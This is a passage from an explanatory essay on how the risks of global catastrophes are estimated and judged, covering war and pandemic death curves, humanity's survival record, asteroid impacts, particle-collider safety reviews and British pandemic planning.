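Hanson had no data to choose between the two, because no recorded event has killed most of humanity. The hard cut-off is difficult to believe as a description of the past, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year would have given humanity less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving the last 5,000 years. The figure could be right for the present only if wars had recently become much more dangerous.

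The soft cut-off fits better with the practical obstacles to extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But Hanson's formula is only one way of allowing for survivors, and another could easily give a figure 100 times higher or lower.

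Vasco Grilo, a researcher who fitted many kinds of curve to records of deaths in conflicts, found a median extinction probability of zero. This means that at least half of the curves gave no chance of extinction, or one too small for the calculation to register. If six of eleven equally credible curves gave zero and the other five gave 1 in 1,000 a year, the median would be zero, but someone who couldn't tell which curve was right should use the average, which is about 1 in 2,200. The average depends almost entirely on the few curves with the heaviest tails, so an analyst who uses it has to justify giving weight to curves that the median effectively ignores. Neither the median nor the average accounts for the chance that every curve is wrong.

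More data of the same kind would not settle which curve is right, because the disagreement is about events larger than any on record. Theories of how disasters grow might help. In a simple model Corral describes, each infected person infects a random number of others. If the average is less than one, the outbreak dies out quickly. If it is more than one, the outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. If it is exactly one, epidemic sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. People take precautions as deaths rise and may relax them as deaths fall, which might push the average towards one in large epidemics. This gives some reason to expect a power law, though Corral considers the model too simple to prove one.

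For wars, the equivalent question is why some conflicts escalate while most stop early. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) examines how escalation and duration produce wars of different sizes. Such research could eventually show whether there is a natural limit on how large wars can become. A very large war might exhaust its armies, supply lines or the public's willingness to fight, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people before any of those limits took effect.

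Changes in technology are the main reason to distrust any curve fitted to past events. Almost all the wars in Clauset's data were fought with weapons that could not have killed a billion people. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now start a world war. Advances in medicine, by contrast, mean that the curve from Marani and colleagues may overstate the risk of natural epidemics today, because they took its shape from centuries when doctors could do little to stop an epidemic. The curve also can't account for diseases that people might design, which is partly why modellers have turned to simulations of future pandemics.

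### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity's long survival is another source of evidence, and it doesn't require a list of disasters. It shows that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes can't have been very high.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction is p a year, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − p)^200,000. This is 10 per cent if p is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if p is 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times longer, so by the same reasoning the risk is probably below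 1 in 870,000 a year.

The method covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of, and requires no assumption about the shape of a curve. But some philosophers and scientists have questioned whether survival is evidence in the ordinary sense, because nobody would be left to record human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

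An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life, each has a 50 per cent chance of a giant impact during a certain period, and an impact wipes out the inhabitants nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape an impact, and 50 are hit but still have inhabitants afterwards. Scientists studying the geology of their own planet will find signs of an impact on only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9 per cent. They may well conclude that impacts are much rarer than the true rate of 50 per cent.

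The bias is strongest for events that nearly always kill everyone. It hardly affects the records of wars and epidemics, since even the Black Death left most people alive, but it is a more serious problem for the survival bound, which concerns extinction itself. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is unlikely to change their results, and they note that the bounds are consistent with extinction rates among mammals and with how long other human-like species typically lasted. This is a fairly good answer, because the fossil record of mammals includes species that died out as well as those that survived. However, a disaster that killed every large mammal at once would still be missing from the record of any planet with people on it.

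Even the strictest bound is far looser than the extended limit lines. The British line allows the death of all 8 billion people once in 800 billion years, which is about 920,000 times stricter than the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year. Humanity would have to last 1.8 trillion years to show by survival alone, with the same 10 per cent test, that natural risks met that line.

The bound also covers only extinction, and a catastrophe can kill almost everyone without causing it. Suppose a natural disaster killed 99 per cent of people every 50,000 years. Humanity could have survived four such disasters since *Homo sapiens* appeared, as long as a few bands of hunter-gatherers recovered each time. The same disaster today would kill 7.9 billion people and probably end industrial civilisation. That civilisation is only about 250 years old, so by the same test its survival rules out only a yearly chance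 of collapse above about 1 in 110.

The record for new technologies is shorter still. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without dying out, but by the 10 per cent test this rules out only an extinction risk above about 1 in 35 a year. For a technology invented last year, survival so far rules out almost no level of extinction risk.

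## How have asteroids and physics experiments been judged?

Asteroids could kill billions of people, and unlike most hazards on that scale, their frequency can be estimated without records of past deaths. Astronomers count the objects near Earth's orbit and the craters on the Moon to work out how often an object of each size should hit. In 2000 a British task force compared the results with safety standards for industrial plants. Around the same time, physicists had to judge the risk from a particle collider that almost certainly couldn't destroy the Earth but would kill everyone if it did.

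### Deaths from impacts

The planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated the deaths from impacts in the journal *Nature* in 1994. The Task Force on Potentially Hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000), which the British government had set up to study asteroids and comets, reprinted their figures. The last column here is a new calculation:

| Event | Diameter | Average deaths | Typical interval | Expected deaths per year |
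|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the Tunguska explosion of 1908 | 50 to 300 m | 5,000 | 250 years | 20 |
| Large regional disaster | 300 m to 1.5 km | 500,000 | 25,000 years | 20 |
| Global catastrophe, low threshold | over 600 m | 1.5 billion | 70,000 years | 21,000 |
| Global catastrophe, nominal threshold | over 1.5 km | 1.5 billion | 500,000 years | 3,000 |
| Global catastrophe, high threshold | over 5 km | 1.5 billion | 6 million years | 250 |
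| Like the impact that killed the dinosaurs | over 10 km | 6 billion | 100 million years | 60 |

The three rows for a global catastrophe are alternatives, because nobody knew how large an asteroid must be to cause one. It would do so mainly by raising enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests. With the nominal size threshold, global catastrophes account for nearly all the expected deaths.

For the 6 billion people then alive, 3,000 deaths a year is an individual risk of 1 in 2 million a year, half the level that HSE considers very low. But the societal risk is far above the British line of slope −1. Extended to 1.5 billion deaths, the line allows one such event in 150 billion years, and the estimated frequency is 300,000 times higher. Even the Tunguska-like events are estimated to be about 2,000 times more frequent than the line allows.

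### The task force's verdict

The task force considered an object about 1 kilometre across that put a quarter of the world's population at risk. Even if such an object struck only once in 100,000 years on average, it wrote, the risk would "significantly exceed a tolerable level" by the safety standards used in Britain. An industrial operator responsible for such a risk would have to reduce it.

The task force printed no calculation, but its conclusion is easy to check. A quarter of humanity was then 1.5 billion people, so the expected deaths are 15,000 a year, which is 1.5 million times what the extended British line allows. That line was meant for a single industrial site, however. The laxest version worked out earlier, which combined the allowances of 120,000 hypothetical plants around the world, would permit 1.5 billion deaths once in 1.25 million years. The task force's asteroid risk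 still exceeds this limit, but only by a factor of about 12. With Chapman and Morrison's nominal threshold the factor is 2.5, and with their high threshold the risk is within the limit. The task force's conclusion therefore holds if asteroids are judged by the limit for a single site. If they are judged by the combined limit for the world's chemical industry, the conclusion depends on how much dust it takes to cause a famine.

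Nigel Holloway, a nuclear risk assessor at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier using British deaths alone. Goddard (1999), in *Collision course to extinction*, reported Holloway's estimate that large impacts happen on average once every 100,000 to a million years, and that one would kill at least 10 million people in the United Kingdom. Holloway compared this risk with the national scrutiny line, which HSE's advisers had drawn for the transport of dangerous goods. Goddard wrote that a nuclear power station above the line would have to close, but a breach only obliged officials to examine the risk more closely.

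At 10 million deaths, the extended British line allows one event in a billion years, and Holloway's asteroid exceeds that limit by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. A combined line for a country with 1,000 plants allows one event in a million years, and the asteroid's frequency is one to ten times that limit.

He also called an asteroid impact "about as likely" as an accident like Chernobyl, which he expected every few hundred years with between 1,000 and 10,000 premature deaths. The two events differ in frequency, but their expected deaths per year are similar. One Chernobyl every 300 years would mean between 3 and 33 deaths a year, and the asteroid means between 10 and 100 in Britain.

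Counting only British deaths makes the asteroid look about 150 times less serious than in the task force's version. If each government acts only on its own share of the deaths, none may think a telescope is worth building, even when it would be worthwhile for the world as a whole. Governments could avoid this problem by adding up their national counts and all acting on the total.

Crowther, Tremayne-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Of The Near Earth Object Impact Hazard*, made a first statistical estimate of the impact risk to Britain and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For impacts on land, they used each country's size and population. For impacts at sea, they worked out how far from the coast an object of a given size could fall and still send a dangerous wave ashore, then estimated the frequency of such impacts from the area of sea within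 that distance. They found the British risk from land impacts high enough to oblige the government to study it in much more detail. They suspected that some crowded countries with long ocean coasts, which they had not studied, faced very serious risks and had no means of estimating them.

### A limit with no operator

Mark Bailey, director of the Armagh Observatory, joked in a letter to a newspaper for universities that the authorities would long since have shut any company as dangerous as asteroids and comets. Harry Atkinson, who chaired the task force, made the same joke about a company that "owned" a 1-kilometre asteroid and failed to reduce the risk. In *Risks to the Earth from impacts of asteroids and comets*, Atkinson pointed out that the owners of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had spent hundreds of millions of dollars because a meltdown once in 100,000 years no longer seemed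 rare enough.

HSE's upper limit works by giving an inspector grounds to stop an activity. An asteroid has no owner and there is no activity to stop, so the limit can't work that way. Hong Kong's engineers had the same problem with landslides, and set a more lenient limit for them than for gas stores. Only the ALARP test still applies to asteroids, and someone has to volunteer to pay for the precautions.

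By that test, the precautions looked cheap. In a statement published by SpaceNews (2000), the campaign group Spaceguard UK estimated that doing nothing about 1-kilometre asteroids cost £120 million a year in British lives. At one impact in 100,000 years, that is £12 trillion per impact, or 12 million lives at £1 million each, which fits Holloway's estimate. The group proposed that Britain spend less than 3 per cent of the annual sum, under £3.6 million a year, mainly on finding and tracking the objects.

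The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, told the House of Lords that a person's long-term chance of dying in an impact was about 1 in 25,000, close to the chance of dying in a plane crash (Hansard, 2001). He accepted the risk but found it hard to make a case for large extra funds because impacts were so infrequent, and he said the work would have to compete with other spending on space and astronomy. An opposition peer, Baroness Miller, had asked how asteroids would rank against health, education and crime. The government later chose the National Space Science Centre in Leicester to house a public information centre, according to SpaceNews.

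A chemical company that exceeded the upper limit could not have defended itself to HSE by saying that its safety budget had to compete with research. The comparison with industrial standards therefore helped to get asteroids onto the agenda, but it did not bind anyone. In 1999, the UK Parliament's science office had doubted that the comparison would help even with the agenda. It noted that impacts lay far outside human experience, and that comparing them with familiar hazards such as car accidents might not be an effective way to win public support.

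### Lowering the risk by looking

Most hazards on an F-N chart are matters of chance, but the orbit of a known asteroid is largely predictable for decades. The statistics therefore describe the asteroids that nobody has found yet. Astronomers can lower the estimated risk by finding more of them and ruling out impacts, without deflecting any.

Atkinson counted about 1,000 near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across. He put impacts at one every 200,000 years, with 1.5 billion deaths each time, which gives 7,500 expected deaths a year. If astronomers found 90 per cent of these objects and showed that none was on course to hit, the remaining 100 would give one impact every 2 million years and 750 expected deaths a year. The risk would still be 75,000 times the limit set by the extended British line.

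The US Congress had already asked NASA to find 90 per cent of objects this size. According to *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022), the survey found no large object on course to strike the Earth for at least the next century. The task force thought comets added between 10 and 30 per cent to the risk from asteroids. Comets are harder to deal with because one from the outer solar system might be visible for less than a year before it hit.

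Astronomers also needed a way to report newly found objects without causing panic. In March 1998 the International Astronomical Union announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass close to Earth in 2028, and newspapers widely quoted a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision. The next day NASA researchers found that the chance was zero. The Parliament's science office described an early proposal for an index with two scales, one for the probability of impact and one for the damage. Astronomers agreed on a scale of this general kind, now called the Torino scale, at a meeting in Turin in June 1999.

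The Palermo scale, which Steven Chesley and colleagues at NASA and in Italy published in 2002, is for specialists. It compares each object with the background, meaning the chance that some object of at least the same energy will hit before the same date:

rating = log₁₀ (P / (f × T))

P is the chance that the object hits, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic. The scale uses f = 0.03 × E^−0.8, where E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT.

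A hypothetical 100-metre asteroid has an energy of 65 megatons and a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth in 20 years. The formula gives a background frequency of 1 in 940 a year, or about 2 per cent over the 20 years. The asteroid's chance of hitting is about 1/200 of that, so its rating is −2.3. A rating of 0 would mean that the asteroid was as dangerous as all others of its size or larger combined.

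This comparison with the background risk is a sensible way to decide which asteroid should get telescope time on a given night. It can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, because the background is only the natural level of risk, and the task force had already found that level intolerable by industrial standards.

By December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, according to the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre (*Newsletter December 2026*, 2026). Of these and the known near-Earth comets, 2,221 had some chance of hitting the Earth, usually a very low one. One of the more worrying recent finds, 2026 WM3, reached a Palermo rating of −3.5 for a possible impact in 2045, or about 1/3,000 of the background risk, and the probability of impact was already falling by the end of November. Most of the smaller objects have not been found. Marks estimates that there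 are over a million asteroids of Tunguska size or larger, so even if every known asteroid were that large, astronomers would have found only about 4 per cent of them.

More observations usually show that an object will not hit Earth. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that radar measurements in 2021 ruled out the last possible impacts of Apophis, including one in 2068. Engineers now also have some evidence that they could prevent a predicted impact. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater across the full width of one side of Dimorphos. A 1-kilometre asteroid of the same density would have about 290 times Dimorphos's mass.

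Britain has joined the International Asteroid Warning Network. The UK Space Agency's *UK boosts planetary defence capability with IAWN membership* (2025) describes an alert threshold above which its operations centre warns the Cabinet Office. That threshold triggers an emergency response to a single object, but no government body has adopted a limit on the total risk from all such objects.

### Is the largest impact too rare to matter?

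Only the impacts in the last row of Chapman and Morrison's table could end humanity, and astronomers mostly ignore them. In *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, Chapman (2003) put the chance of an object over 10 kilometres hitting the Earth at less than 1 in a million per century, and labelled such impacts "of no practical concern". No asteroid of that size was in an orbit that crossed the Earth's, so the only objects that large that could hit the Earth were comets.

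In effect, this sets a high floor on frequency. One in a million per century is 1 in 100 million a year, ten times the floor that Hong Kong's assessors use for gas tanks. It allows up to 80 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people.

Marks, a philosopher, objects that this accounts for probability but not for the size of the loss. A 10-kilometre comet might reach the Earth less than a year after its discovery, while building and testing a mission to stop it would take far longer. Nuclear explosives are the only mature technology for stopping such an object, so he argues for having them ready to launch or already in space.

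Marks is right that a low probability alone doesn't settle the matter, but the same arithmetic applies to his proposal to keep nuclear devices ready. If doing so raised the yearly chance of a war that killed everyone by more than 1 in 100 million, the devices would be expected to kill more people than they saved, even if they stopped every comet. Lord Sainsbury had raised a similar worry in the Lords, quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that deflection technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids. Marks accepts the danger but replies that any technology powerful enough to deflect an asteroid or comet would share it, so waiting for a safer one gains little. That is a reason not to wait, but it doesn't show that the devices would reduce the total risk.

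### Three in a million

Asteroid impacts are certain to happen eventually, so the main uncertainty is how often. A disaster caused by a physics experiment may be impossible, and someone has to decide how confident we must be of that before accepting the risk.

In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a third colleague analysed the physics and found no reasonable way for it to happen. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported that Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was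 slightly lower.

Compton's figure does not seem to come from any calculation. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found no probability in the Los Alamos analysis and no way to derive one from it. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

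The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may still show what risk Compton thought he could accept, since he never corrected Buck's account. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of 3 in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. A leader during a world war might well have accepted that number, but he would also have been accepting it on behalf of people in neutral countries.

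### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. For a strangelet to cause a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive as it slowed down, and absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions.

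They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble the collider's. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. Two teams used this kind of reasoning to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. Wit Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the question for Brookhaven, used the Moon. Arnon Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode, and their main bound was 2 in 100 million.

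Dar's team called this probability "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it obvious that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called the multiplication "absurd", but regulators calculate expected deaths the same way for chemical plants.

The figure of 120 deaths is the highest consistent with the evidence from nature alone. Kent stressed that such a bound is not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and according to the accepted theory it was. The bound matters because both teams had at first presented the evidence from nature as sufficient without the theory.

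Busza's team had gone further. The first version of its paper described bounds as high as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how this happened. If the collider were certain to destroy the Earth, then on the team's most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving all of them would be practically nil. The Moon's survival therefore seems like overwhelming evidence of safety, but it can't rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. At that level of risk, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon survives with a probability of 37 per cent.

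After Kent's criticism, the team removed the reassuring phrases, tightened its bounds by a factor of ten, and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Its most cautious bound was now 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths, and the team based its case on the theory. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, which Brookhaven's website still linked to in 2003.

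### How small would be small enough?

Kent then tried to work out what limit the physicists should have met, and arrived at three figures.

For the first, he asked that the experiment's expected deaths be well below one. With 6 billion people alive, this meant that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's whole life had to be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 6 billion. He supported this with the standard assumptions that people are averse to risk and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one.

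The second figure comes from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the people living closest to a waste site to face a yearly risk of serious harm below 1 in a million, and Kent assumed a typical accident there would kill about five people. An accident that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so its chance should be about a billion times smaller, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

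Although Kent doesn't use the term, this is a limit line of slope −1, anchored at five deaths and 1 in a million a year. It is about 2,000 times stricter than the British industrial line. The anchor is open to question because the Board's rule limited each person's risk, but Kent read it as a limit on accidents that kill a group. The Board also accepted risks of up to 1 in 100,000 a year while operators worked to reduce them, so an equally fair reading would give 10⁻¹⁴.

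Kent's third figure includes people not yet born. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century, a catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the present population, and the limit tightens to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admits that counting future people is controversial. By coincidence, his limit is close to the one given by extending the Dutch industrial line to the present population, because that line lowers the allowed frequency with the square of the number of deaths.

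| Limit or bound | Yearly chance | Expected deaths per year among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's team, most cautious bound | 1 in a million | 6,000 |
| Dar's team, main bound | 2 in a billion | 12 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 6 |
| Kent, one expected death in ten years | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| Busza's team, least cautious bound | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.012 |
| British industrial line, extended | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
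| Kent, from nuclear waste | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000006 |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The bounds based on evidence from nature alone vary by a factor of 500,000, depending on what one assumes about strangelets, and the proposed limits vary by a factor of 10 trillion.

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed the "asteroid test" in the table. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since some people could survive the impact, the natural risk of extinction might be 1 in a billion a year. An experiment would pass the test if it added less risk than that. A stricter version required it to add far less.

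Kent knew thoughtful people who found the asteroid test reasonable, and others who, like him, found it irrational. He argued that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could hardly defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He also denied that asteroids were an unavoidable risk, and asteroid surveys have since strengthened this objection. If astronomers show that no large asteroid is on its way, the estimated natural risk falls, and a collider that had passed the test could then fail it even though its own risk had not changed. The test also doesn't limit how many experiments may each add a risk of 1 in a billion.

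Critics also complained that Kent counted the possible harms of an experiment and ignored its benefits. He agreed in part, since a discovery might one day save many lives, and a small chance of that could outweigh a chance of disaster as low as 10⁻¹⁵. But the physicists had said that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it.

Others feared that limits this strict would stop collider experiments and many other activities. Kent thought this defeatist, because more theoretical work and a cautious programme of preliminary experiments could have lowered Brookhaven's bounds considerably. He conceded that some experiments might have to wait, or never happen. One objection was that people value things besides survival and take risks for pleasure all the time. Kent replied that policy is based on counting lives because nearly everyone cares about them, and that no other basis had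 as much support. He wanted society, with the help of experts who had no stake in the next experiment, to agree on acceptable risks before it took place.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Even an agreed limit would leave a problem of evidence. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a tiny calculated risk can be much smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

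P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only the first factor, P(X given A). The argument behind that probability can fail because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone made a calculation error.

This example uses Dar's bound of 2 in 100 million as the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. It assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula, which covers the case of a flawed argument, is then 1 in 10 million, five times Dar's bound. The total chance of disaster is 1.2 in 10 million, which raises the expected deaths from 120 to about 720.

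The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite was right, but a later bomb calculation did contain such a flaw. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The formula's weak point is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. A flaw in the proof that a collider is safe doesn't make the collider dangerous. If a physicist has separate grounds for thinking the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion even if the proof is flawed, the second half of the formula shrinks to 1 in a trillion and hardly matters. But that estimate can't depend on the failed argument, and for an unprecedented event there may be little other evidence.

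The formula poses a bigger problem for the extended limit lines. At 8 billion deaths, the British limit is once in 800 billion years. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1 in 800 million a year, or the experiment breaches the limit however good the original result was. For Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, that chance must be below 1 in a trillion. Showing that an experiment meets a limit this low takes several arguments that don't share the same weakness.

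### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, John Ellis and four other physicists reviewed for CERN the disasters it might cause. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole programme without destroying the planet.

Critics had pointed out that this comparison might not hold for microscopic black holes, which worried the public most. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, but one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay and grow. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analyzed this case in 2008, and the safety review used their results.

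Under established theory, the collider could not make black holes at all, and if it did, they should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate and carried an electric charge, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. For stable black holes with no charge, Giddings and Mangano showed that many would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime. Cosmic rays would also have made any faster-growing ones by striking white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs and neutron stars that are billions of years old.

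This is much better than a single bound, because an error in the theory of evaporation would leave the evidence from the stars intact. If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, all three would fail only once in a million cases. But the layers aren't fully independent. If all three shared an assumption, such as what cosmic rays are made of, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, they would fail together at least once in 1,000 cases, just as an earthquake could damage both the chlorine plant's tank and its water curtain. Ord and his co-authors praised the thoroughness of CERN's case but did not consider it infallible.

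Ellis and colleagues concluded there was no basis for concern. They did not say how small a risk would have been acceptable, so CERN switched on the collider without the agreed risk limit Kent had asked for.

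## Is there a limit for the risk of causing a pandemic?

A government could in principle hold a laboratory to a limit line for the risk of an accident that starts a pandemic, as it does a chemical plant. Natural pandemics, like asteroids, have no operator to regulate. Modellers have drawn something close to an F-N curve for natural pandemics, but experts have disagreed by a factor of millions about the frequency for laboratory accidents.

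### Simulating next year 100,000 times

The curves fitted to historical epidemics differed most for the largest epidemics. Insurers also have too little data on earthquakes and hurricanes, so they simulate thousands of possible disasters and count the results. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) applied this method to pandemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. Most of the team worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company.

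For each simulated outbreak, the model draws the disease's features from ranges based on past outbreaks. It then simulates the disease's worldwide spread until transmission stops, allowing for travel, medical care and government measures. The team simulated 100,000 versions of "next year". The yearly chance of a pandemic with 10 million or more deaths is the number of simulated years in which one begins, divided by 100,000.

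Modellers call the result an exceedance curve. It is almost the same as an F-N curve, except that it counts years with at least one such event rather than the events themselves, which makes little difference when events are rare. A later book chapter of the same title, also by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, gives these figures for influenza and coronaviruses. The last column is a new calculation:

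| Deaths worldwide, N or more | Chance per year | Times above the extended British line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 6.3 million |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 42 million |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 65 million |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 60 million |
| 220 million | 0.1% | 22 million |

At 100 million deaths, the curve is also 500 times above the combined limit for a world with 120,000 chemical plants.

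The average is 2.5 million deaths a year, mostly from events so rare that few people will experience one. Half of the simulated outbreaks kill about 120 people on average. The 1.4 per cent that kill more than 50 million account for 68 per cent of all deaths.

The simulated curve falls much more steeply than the historical power laws. Between 25 million and 220 million deaths, the frequency falls by a factor of 26, while Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.62 would make it fall by a factor of about 4. In the model, diseases run out of people to infect, and governments respond. The team warns that these assumptions might fail in an extreme pandemic, because drastic measures could stop the disease sooner, or society could collapse and many more people would die. The published margins of error don't include this uncertainty, only the random variation among simulated years. Outsiders can't test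 the assumptions, since most of the model's code is proprietary.

The best-known result is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of starting in any year, or about an even chance over 25 years. The chapter's own table suggests a higher chance, giving 4.2 per cent, or once in 24 years, for a pandemic with 10 million deaths or more. Madhav and colleagues put the direct deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 at 11 to 12 million, whereas a chance of 2 to 3 per cent corresponds to a pandemic with roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. Deaths after 2021 would explain part of the difference.

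The team calls its estimates a lower bound because they exclude bacterial diseases, diseases carried by insects, and anything unknown to science, as well as bioterrorism and laboratory accidents.

### What governments do with the estimates

The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the 2023 paper, used the results to advise on how an international fund for pandemic preparedness should spend its money. The British government also estimates how likely a pandemic is and how many people it would kill, but for its own emergency planning. It published the current *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July.

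The UK government's *National Risk Register* scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. In the previous edition (2025), the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000. The planning scenario for a pandemic assumes that half the population falls ill and 2.5 per cent of those people die, according to a government document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. That comes to about 840,000 deaths, the figure in the health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. A disease that killed 1,100 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as this scenario.

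The band starts at almost the same number as Hong Kong's vertical line, which nearly forbids accidents with more than 1,000 deaths. But in Britain, a score of 5 means that planners need stockpiles and response teams. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a pandemic as catastrophic, with a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years, and puts it in the same box of the chart as a failure of the drinking water supply. No box is labelled unacceptable. The UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a more detailed list of health risks from England's public health agency, is also a planning document.

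We also can't plot the register's pandemic directly on an F-N chart, because each point requires the deaths and the frequency of the same event, and the register's figures may not match in this way. The scenario's 840,000 deaths are about 1.25 per cent of the British population. In the Ginkgo simulations, a pandemic that kills at least 1 per cent of the world's population has a chance of about 4 per cent over five years, which is below the register's range. One likely reason is that the British death toll is for a pandemic in which nobody intervenes, whereas the simulations include vaccines and other measures. An unmitigated scenario is still useful for estimating how many hospital beds might be needed.

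The register also leaves out extremes, because it describes the worst plausible version of each risk after discarding "highly unlikely" ones. An older version of the method, described in another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), let officials leave out a scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years. The document also gives this threshold as 0.00001 per cent, which is 1 in 10 million. This frequency floor applies however many people the event would kill.

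The 2025 register's entry on laboratory accidents shows the effect of discarding extreme outcomes. It rated the impact of an accidental release of a dangerous pathogen as "limited" and its chance as below 0.2 per cent over five years. A release that started a pandemic would belong in the top impact band, so the scenario must describe a much smaller outbreak. Yet the UK government warns in its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) that the risk of accidental release is growing as more high-containment laboratories open around the world.

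### How likely is an accidental pandemic?

In 2011 two research teams, one led by the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus would infect a laboratory worker and escape.

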